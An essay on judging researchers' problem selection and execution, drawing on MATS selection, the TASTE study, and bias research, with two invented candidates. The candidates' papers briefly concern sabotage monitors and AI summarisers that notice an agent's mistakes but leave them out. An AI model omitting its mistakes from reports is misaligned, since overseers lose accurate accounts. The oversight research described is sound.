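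For his MATS stream, Nanda asks applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on a mechanistic interpretability problem of their choice and send him a write-up of what they learned. They can spend up to two more hours on a summary. His criteria include the choice of an interesting problem, technical skill, scepticism and clear writing. Applicants may use AI tools for anything, and he recommends that they do, because he wants to see how well they would do as researchers with the tools they would really use.

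This holds the field, the working time and the judge roughly constant, and lets applicants choose the problem mostly freely, though Nanda publishes a long list of suggestions and says he will be more excited about work that matches his interests. Applicants can also study for as long as they like beforehand, so people with more free time have an advantage.

In the additive model, every applicant is like Ana working only on her own problems, and a single overall mark can't show how much of her success came from her choice of problems. Nanda can learn more by reading the write-ups, where he can see that someone answered a dull question immaculately or ran out of time on a good one. A large pool of applicants also helps. When several of them take the same problem from his list, their results differ mostly because of execution and judgement within the project.

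The time limit favours problems that yield something within a couple of days. That suits someone who works as Perez does, but an applicant whose best questions need months of preparation will have to choose a lesser one. Nanda says the process is still very noisy, and he doesn't rely on it alone. About 32 applicants go on to a five-week online phase that ends in a two-week research sprint, and about eight of those join the 12-week programme. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) announced the same numbers for the following summer. Applicants do the sprint in pairs, which again makes it hard to tell who contributed what.

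Five of the eight scholars in one of Nanda's earlier cohorts had little experience with interpretability. He says they did very well, so the task can identify people whose records would not have got them an interview, though nobody knows how many good researchers it misses.

MATS's central assessments keep much more the same across applicants. Applicants to its empirical track take one or two standardised tests of research taste and technical implementation before they apply to particular streams, according to MATS's page on the winter 2027 programme. One successful applicant reported that the taste test for autumn 2026 took about an hour and a half and described a fictional situation involving AI, and that applicants had to come up with hypotheses and decide which follow-ups to do first.

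| | Nanda's task | MATS's standardised tests |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the problem | The applicant, with suggestions | MATS |
| Same task for everyone | No | Yes |
| Time | About 12 hours, 20 at most | 1.5 to 5 hours for each test |
| AI tools | Encouraged | Only where a test permits them |
| Evidence about | Problem selection and execution together | Within-project judgement and execution separately |

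A poor programmer can do well on the taste test because it involves little or no building, while the coding test isolates programming skill. Together they separate thinking from building better than Nanda's task does. Like TasteVal, though, they don't test problem selection, because MATS supplies the situation. Some mentors later ask applicants for a research proposal, which does involve choosing a problem.

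Coding tests are also a limited measure of execution. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS hired a company to test some applicants' general programming skills. Among accepted scholars, 40% got a perfect score, compared with 15% of applicants, and MATS still turned down some people with perfect scores. The test couldn't rank the best programmers because so many got the top mark. The gap between scholars and applicants is also partly circular, since MATS used the scores to decide whom to accept.

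MATS accepts about 4 to 7% of applicants, so having been a fellow is some evidence of ability, though mostly of whatever the tests measured and the chosen mentor looked for.

An assessor who wants separate evidence of each ability could combine the two designs. The applicant would first propose three questions, with reasons, without investigating them. They would then spend a day or two on one question that the assessor sets for all applicants. The second part would be fairly easy to mark, but the proposals would be harder because someone has to decide which questions are good.

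### How far experts agree on a good problem

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, provide the best available figures on whether AI safety researchers agree about this. To test how well AI models judge research proposals, they collected human judgements for comparison. Starting from 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to Anthropic's fellows, they had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 new ones, three for each of 45 prompts. Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. A 5 meant an idea worthy of a full-time, experienced alignment researcher, a 3 something a fellow might suggest over lunch, and a 1 typical output from a language model.

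Four researchers independently scored the proposals for each prompt. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements within each pair, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement between researchers from different pairs, who hadn't discussed the proposals with each other. They counted how often two researchers preferred the same proposal, leaving out cases where either had given both proposals the same score. Without these ties, people who scored at random would agree 50% of the time.

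| Judgements | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Before discussion, any level of confidence | 53% |
| After discussion, any level of confidence | 49% |
| Before discussion, strong confidence | 59% |
| After discussion, strong confidence | 68% |
| Final set: as above, with scores at least 2 points apart | 77% |

The first figure is hardly better than chance, as the paper notes. Discussion alone didn't help. Agreement rose clearly above chance only when Baig and colleagues also counted only the judgements in which one of the two researchers had reported strong confidence. The 68% comes from only 65 comparisons. If these were independent, the true figure could be anywhere from about 57% to 79%, and the range is probably wider because the same proposals appear in several comparisons. The 68% was also the highest figure among the six combinations of confidence and stage, so a repeat of the study might well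 find less agreement.

The 77% figure is for pairs that Baig and colleagues selected because a confident researcher thought one proposal was clearly better. They selected 92 such pairs and left seven out of the calculation because of ties. Many pairs combined proposals from different prompts, so often no second researcher had scored both, and the comparison sometimes used one person's score for the first proposal and another's for the second. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals. Two of the ten researchers supplied the preferred answer for 65 of the 92 pairs, so the final figure depends a lot on how far other people share those two researchers' views.

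Agreement is also different from being right. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher independently spots it with probability *p*. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Agreement of 53% then corresponds to a *p* of about 0.62, and 68% to a *p* of 0.8. So individual experts may be better judges than their poor agreement suggests. But the formula gives the same 53% if each picks the worse proposal 62% of the time. Researchers who make the same mistakes because they have read the same papers can also agree almost perfectly and be wrong. All ten experts came from MATS or Constellation, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which were worth doing.

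The proposals may also have been unusually hard to tell apart, because Baig and colleagues had used models to filter out weaker ones, first cutting 80 per prompt to 20 and then choosing three. Experts would probably agree more often when choosing between an important question and a pointless one. But a hiring panel's choice is closer to the one in TASTE, because the obviously weak candidates are gone by the final round.

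The recorded discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 23% of cases they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In 21% they weighed importance, novelty and tractability differently. In 17% one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. They had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each, and a busy panel may spend less time than that.

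A panel can reduce the misreadings by having at least two people score each proposal independently and say how confident they are before discussing it. It should treat a small difference in scores as a tie. It can also give more weight to things that are easier to check, such as whether the applicant knows the earlier work, whether the first experiment could answer the question, and which result would make them give up. When panel members disagree because they expect different results, it is useful to ask the applicant about that difference. Models can't yet score proposals for the panel. In the August test, the best one, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, and the others did no better than chance.

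### Trial periods

A proposal shows what someone would like to work on, but not what they do when the first experiment disappoints. A trial period can show this if it lasts long enough. Organisations told MATS that three-month fellowship projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who execute well only under close supervision. In the probe project, for example, the fellow had his own idea in week seven of ten, which left three weeks to see what he would do with it.

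Some of the same organisations wanted trials of only four weeks, purely for hiring. They would get less research out of each trial but could screen four to five times as many candidates. The two requests suit different employers, although MATS calls the four-week suggestion paradoxical. Four weeks is probably enough for a lead with an existing agenda to see whether someone produces sound results and works well with the team, but it is much too short to show whether they could run a project without the lead.

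Fellows can get a longer trial by applying to extend their time at MATS by 6 to 12 months, with more independence. MATS reports that about 80% of those who applied in recent cohorts got in, so an extension on a CV is weak evidence by itself. The assessor needs to ask what the fellow decided to do with the extra months. In August 2026 MATS also launched a residency of 6 to 24 months for researchers who want to pursue their own agendas, with a track for people founding a new agenda or organisation. Two years is long enough to watch somebody make several choices and abandon a bad one. But the residency is for people who already have a substantial body of work, and its first winter intake doesn't begin until early 2027.

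Employers may soon have more reason to seek this kind of evidence. In late 2025 technical organisations still strongly preferred Iterators, but most of those MATS interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI does more of the day-to-day work on experiments. The report's author said in reply to a comment that AI companies wanted something like a mixture of the two, or at least Iterators with extreme research taste.

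This is a forecast by a small group of people, and the vacancies may never appear. MATS hadn't formally checked how well its 2024 findings held up. In 2024 "Connector" meant someone who linked theory to experiments, but in the later interviews it means someone who creates entirely new research paradigms. Very few people do that, and an employer who says it wants more Connectors may really want Iterators who can choose their own next project.

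A trial can test for that more modest ability if the lead stops choosing the problems partway through. In an eight-week trial, she could assign the first question herself, ideally one that a colleague has already answered, so that she can compare the candidate's execution with the colleague's. In week four, the candidate would write a page describing three possible projects, which one he prefers, and what result would make him stop working on it. She would then let him pursue that project, even if she would have chosen another.

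After four more weeks, the lead can see whether he overlooked an obviously better option, whether his first experiment tested the assumption most likely to fail, and whether he stopped when he had written that he should. She still won't know whether his question was important. She should pay him properly, since otherwise only people with savings could afford to take part. Many people with jobs or families won't be able to spare eight weeks even if paid, and for them she will have to rely on references and a shorter test. A candidate who completes the trial but doesn't get the job will still have a dated proposal in his own words, which the next assessor can read.

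## Weighing the evidence: two records assessed from start to finish

Karim and Ines are invented researchers, each with three years of experience and four papers, two of them at leading conferences. Someone skimming their publication lists would struggle to choose between them. Suppose an assessor has also read the contribution statements, old proposals and mentors' project pages, and has spoken to a referee for each candidate.

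### Karim: four papers on other people's questions

Karim's mentor studies monitors, which are AI models that check the work of other AI models for sabotage.

| Paper | Who posed the question | Karim's role | Follow-up | Uptake by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A set of sabotaged programs for testing monitors | Mentor, on her project page before he arrived | First author, built the set | Paper 2, as the mentor had planned | Six outside groups use the set |
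| 2. Does a monitor catch more if it can read the agent's reasoning? | Mentor | First author, ran every experiment | Paper 3, suggested by the mentor's colleague | Two groups repeated it with the same result |
| 3. Can a cheap monitor decide which cases an expensive one should see? | The mentor's colleague | Second author, wrote the software | None | One company uses the software |
| 4. Do the results hold for five newer models? | The funder | First author, supervised coding agents | None yet | Too early to tell |

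Paper 1 is strong evidence of skilled execution, because six groups worked with the test set Karim built and would probably have found any serious fault. But his mentor came up with the question.

Paper 2 is the best of the four. Halfway through, Karim noticed that some of the test programs had been in the monitor's training data, which made the monitor look better than it was. He replaced them and reran everything. Catching and fixing the problem took within-project judgement. The two successful repeats make it likely that the final result is right.

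Paper 3 adds a little more evidence that other people can rely on Karim's software. Paper 4 adds almost nothing, because agents did most of the work and the funder, not Karim, chose its dull question.

The assessor can be highly confident that Karim executes very well. Karim chose none of the questions in the record, so the assessor can't tell from it how well he chooses problems.

### Ines: two questions of her own

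Ines studies the summaries that people read when they don't have time to check everything a coding agent has done. Another AI model usually writes them.

| Paper | Who posed the question | Ines's role | Follow-up | Uptake by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. How often do AI summaries of long documents contain errors? | Mentor | First author | Paper 2, her idea | Cited as background |
| 2. How often do summaries of an agent's work leave out its mistakes? | Ines, the only author credited with conception | First author, tested one model | Paper 3, her idea | A few citations |
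| 3. Did the summariser overlook those mistakes, or notice them and leave them out? | Ines | First author, later published a correction | None, as she changed jobs | Two outside groups are studying the distinction |
| 4. Which instructions produce better summaries? | Her new manager | Second author | None | None |

Paper 1 shows competent work on an assigned question. In paper 2, Ines moved from errors in general to the errors that matter most to a supervisor. The summaries left out 36 of 120 mistakes, or 30%. With so few examples, the true rate for that model could be from about 22% to 38%, and she tested no other models. The experiment is rough, but it shows that the problem isn't rare.

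Paper 3 is the most informative about how she chooses problems. In it, she tests whether a summariser fails to report mistakes because it overlooks them or because it notices them and leaves them out. A company might need a stronger model in the first case but only new instructions in the second. Paper 2's findings made the question worth asking. The execution was careless, though. An outsider found mislabelled data, and correcting it cut the share of omitted mistakes that the model had noticed from 60% to 45%. Her main conclusion, that both kinds of failure occur, survived.

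The problem in paper 4 came from Ines's manager, so the paper doesn't change the assessment of how well she chooses problems. Her former mentor remembers a particular afternoon when she argued for dropping the study he had planned and doing paper 2 instead, and he can repeat her reasons.

Her execution is fair, with one worrying lapse. Her problem selection looks promising, but paper 3 grew out of paper 2, so her two choices count for less than two independent successes would.

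### Putting odds on Ines's problem selection

An assessor can make "promising" more precise with likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is how common a piece of evidence is among people who have an ability, divided by how common it is among people who lack it. If the evidence is twice as common among researchers who choose problems well as among those who don't, seeing it doubles the odds that a researcher chooses problems well. If it is equally common in both groups, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same.

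Suppose 20% of researchers at Ines's stage choose problems well, which is odds of 1 to 4. Choosing well could mean being likely to spend two free years on a question that informed outsiders would later call worthwhile. In the table, we start with 1,000 such researchers and keep only those who share each of Ines's three signals. All the percentages are illustrative, chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

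| | Choose well | Don't | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at this stage | 200 | 800 | 1 to 4 |
| Credited with conception (60% of good choosers, 30% of the rest) | 120 | 240 | 1 to 2 |
| Outsiders took up the follow-up (30% and 10%) | 36 | 24 | 3 to 2 |
| A specific reference (50% and 25%) | 18 | 6 | 3 to 1 |

The same calculation in one line is

1/4 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 3

Odds of 3 to 1 are a probability of 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. Six of the 24 researchers with records like Ines's still don't choose problems well.

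Multiplying like this is right only if each signal adds something that the earlier ones didn't. Suppose Ines's mentor wrote the contribution statement, then recommended paper 3 to both outside groups, then gave the reference. If he thinks too highly of her, all three signals are inflated together. The credit might still double the odds, and the uptake might double them instead of tripling them, since the groups did decide to spend their own time on the question. The reference would mostly repeat what the mentor had already said in the statement, so its ratio would be about 1. Together the signals would only quadruple the odds:

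1/4 × 4 = 1

That is 1 to 1, or 50%. To find out which calculation is closer, the assessor can ask the outside groups how they heard of the paper and ask a co-author other than the mentor where the idea came from.

The starting odds matter just as much. The same three independent signals give a 57% probability that Ines chooses problems well if only one researcher in ten does, and 92% if half do. Two assessors who disagree about her may just disagree about how rare the skill is, but they will discover this only if both write down their starting odds.

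The evidence about Karim barely changes the odds that he chooses problems well. His work on other people's questions has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because researchers at his stage mostly do such work whether or not they choose well. If Nanda is right that good judgement partly carries over from one kind of decision to another, spotting the contaminated test programs might have a ratio of 1.2, which would take Karim from 20% to 23%. Reporting 23% as a finding about him would be misleading, because nearly all of it comes from the 20% assumed for everyone at his stage.

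### Three jobs, three decisions

A lead with an established agenda should hire Karim, because the mislabelled data matters to her and it makes little difference whether the figure for Ines is 50% or 75%.

A funder backing independent work should prefer Ines. If the funder is satisfied with a one-in-three chance that a grantee chooses problems well, Ines qualifies whether her chance is 75% or 50%, so the funder needn't spend a week finding out whether her signals share a source. It would do better to pay someone to check her data. If Karim applied too, the funder could ask him for three questions of his own, since his record gives no reason to think they would be bad.

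A board choosing the head of a new group might want at least 70%. The shared source matters here, because Ines passes at 75% and fails at 50%. The right finding is "not enough evidence", with a note of the two phone calls that could settle the question. The board would also have to ask whether one line of work on summaries is enough evidence, and whether she can manage people. It can't appoint Karim on this record either, but it could offer him a trial in which he chooses the second project.

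"Not enough evidence" is the right finding when the answer depends mostly on the starting odds, as with Karim, or when reasonable assumptions lead to different decisions, as with Ines and the board. It is the wrong finding when every reasonable assumption leads to the same decision, and it shouldn't be used as a polite way of saying no. An employer who could afford both Karim and Ines might do best to hire both, because if the additive model is roughly right, Karim working on Ines's questions would produce better papers than either has so far.

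### Five ways to get them wrong

| Error | How to notice it |
|---|---|
| Crediting the mentor's choice to the student | The praise is for the question, and nobody has asked who posed it |
| Reading assigned work as proof of poor problem selection | The low mark doesn't refer to any choice the candidate made |
| Letting polish colour every rating | A well-written record gets nearly the same high mark for everything |
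| Rewarding novelty as such | The assessor can explain that nobody has done this before, but not who would use the answer |
| Taking agreement with one's own views for good judgement | Everyone the assessor rates highly shares the assessor's opinion of the field |

The first two errors treat a person's situation as part of the person. Experienced selectors make this mistake even when they have the relevant figures. Swift, Moore and colleagues (2013), in *Inflated Applicants*, asked 23 admissions staff at a selective American university to judge nine fictional applicants. The staff knew that the applicants' colleges were equally good but that some graded much more generously than others. They admitted 72% of the applicants from generous colleges and 12% of those from strict ones, although both groups had done equally well compared with their classmates. Below-average applicants from generous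 colleges had a slightly better chance of admission than above-average applicants from strict ones, 30% against 26%.

The staff did know that they should account for a college's average grade. When asked, they typically said it should matter about as much as the applicant's own. Some may have suspected, despite the instructions, that the colleges with generous grading had better students. A mentor with excellent questions can improve a researcher's record much as a generous college raises an applicant's grades, and an assessor who has just learned that the mentor posed the question may still forget to allow for it.

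A famous name can also change how good the question looks. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) had reviewers judge a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher. Smith and Inoua also helped run the study. Each reviewer saw a manuscript with Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name. Among reviewers whose invitations had named nobody, 23% recommended rejection when they saw Smith's name, 48% when they saw no name and 65% when they saw Inoua's. Smith's name also raised ratings of whether the subject was worth investigating, and even of whether the figures and tables were appropriate.

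That was one paper, and few mentors have a Nobel prize. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* found that authors' countries and institutions made much less difference to how reviewers judged abstracts. But if Karim's mentor is well known, her name could easily improve the marks for his graphs and for the questions, which weren't his.

### Polish, novelty and agreement

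Writing quality also affects ratings. In *Writing Matters*, a randomised experiment by Feld, Lines and Ross (2023), professional editors spent an average of six hours on each of 30 papers by economics PhD students. Thirty economists then each judged five edited papers and five originals. They rated the edited versions 0.2 standard deviations better and were 8.4 percentage points more likely to accept them for a conference. Two of the study's three authors work for the company that did the editing, but they had registered the design in advance.

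Some of this effect may be fair, since a clearer introduction helps readers see what is good about a paper. But the economists typically spent four and a half minutes on each paper, and a panel with fifty applications may not spend much longer. Ines's rough papers would suffer from such a quick reading.

Asking assessors whether polish influenced them won't help much. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, showed 118 students one of two filmed interviews with the same lecturer, who was warm in one and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version liked his appearance, mannerisms and accent much more. Other students, who watched the films without sound, rated his looks and mannerisms about the same in both, so the difference came from what he said. Most of the students who were asked denied that liking or disliking him had affected their other ratings. Those who had seen the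 cold version believed the reverse, that his accent and mannerisms had made them dislike him.

The evidence on novelty is more mixed. In the study by Si and colleagues, the AI system's ideas seemed more novel until people carried them out. One proposal won praise because native speakers would judge the model's answers. The researcher who carried it out replaced the speakers with an AI judge to save money, and a reviewer of the finished paper then complained that no humans had checked the results. But *Is novel research worth doing?*, a study of peer review at 49 journals, found that reviewers' recommendations had little to do with how novel a paper was, so this error may be less common than the others. Karim's fourth paper isn't novel, but a company deciding whether to rely on monitors would still want to know the answer.

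Agreement is the hardest of the five to detect, because a candidate who shares the assessor's views seems sensible. The researchers in the *TASTE* study agreed so little that one assessor's approval is weak evidence that a question is good. An assessor who thinks summaries are a distraction could write out the best case for Ines's question before marking her down, to see whether they object to her reasoning or only to her conclusion. An assessor who loves the topic should write out the best case against her question for the same reason.

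### Rating the parts separately

A single overall mark would probably favour Karim, judging by how grant reviewers score applications. Eblen, Wagner and colleagues (2016) analysed 123,707 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, in *How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes*. Reviewers scored several criteria separately, including "significance" (roughly, the choice of problem) and "approach" (the plan for carrying it out). On an overall scale from 10 to 90, a one-point improvement in approach was associated with a 7.6-point improvement in the overall score, compared with 3.4 points for significance.

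The two scores were also correlated at 0.72. That could be a halo effect, but Nisbett and Wilson point out that correlated ratings can't prove one, because people who are good at one thing may really be good at others. An assessor who sees two almost identical marks should therefore recheck the evidence for each, without assuming that one is wrong.

Since January 2025, reviewers using NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework* have given one score for importance and another for rigour and feasibility. The NIH (2025) guide for reviewers summarises these as "Should it be done?" and "Can it be done well?" Reviewers no longer score the researchers. They record only whether the team has enough expertise and resources for the project, a change meant to limit the influence of reputation. The framework also warns that a project without novel concepts may still be critically important.

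NIH judges projects, so an assessor of people needs a different form. It should have separate lines for problem selection, within-project judgement and execution, each with room for the evidence and the assessor's confidence. "Not enough evidence" should be a separate option, because somebody might later average in a blank as a zero or a three, which would be unfair to people like Karim. It may help to rate the mentor as well, so that reviewers can record their admiration for a mentor separately from their rating of the candidate. The US National Cancer Institute does this for one of its early-career awards, according to *Evaluation of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) Pathway to Independence Award (K99/R00)*.

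| | Karim | Ines |
|---|---|---|
| Problem selection | Not enough evidence | Good, low to moderate confidence |
| Within-project judgement | Very good, high confidence | Good, moderate confidence |
| Execution | Excellent, high confidence | Fair, moderate confidence |

Separate ratings seem to make assessors more consistent. In *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*, Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006) had some people give conference talks one overall rating and others rate them on five criteria. Raters who used the five criteria agreed with one another more, though in a second experiment, with posters, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

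The order of the ratings may matter too. In *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024), online workers who rated several criteria at once gave scores closer together, probably because of a halo effect. A panel could therefore rate every candidate's execution first, then every candidate's problem selection. The overall verdict should come last. Daniel Kahneman, who helped devise a procedure of this kind for business decisions, said in an interview quoted by the NZ Herald that one of its main purposes was "to delay intuition".

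Hiding names for part of the process should also help. *Blinding reduces institutional prestige bias during initial review of applications* reports that, for one award to young scientists, making applications anonymous reduced the advantage of prestigious institutions but didn't remove it. An assessor of Karim and Ines has to know who posed each question, so she can't hide the names throughout. But she could first read the papers without names to judge how good the questions and experiments are, then use the names to work out who deserves credit.

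Hiring research gives some reason to expect that assessing records this way leads to better decisions. SIOP's *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance* reports that structured interviews, where every candidate gets the same questions, may be the best predictor of job performance. The revised estimates listed in Master-HR's *New study providing updated validity estimates* put their correlation with performance at 0.42, compared with 0.19 for unstructured interviews. Squaring 0.42 gives the share of the variation in performance that structured interviews explain, about 18%, so most of it remains unexplained. The estimates also come from jobs in general, where performance is easier to judge than in alignment research.

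Grant panels may do even worse. *Factors influencing the scientific performance of Momentum grant holders* looked at the first 117 groups to win that grant and found almost no correlation between the panel's scores and what the groups later published. This is a harsh test because it includes only winners, and the panel may have been quite good at separating them from the applicants it rejected. A panel that wants to know how well it judges problem selection should keep its forms for all applicants, including those it rejected, and compare them two or three years later with the questions the applicants went on to choose.
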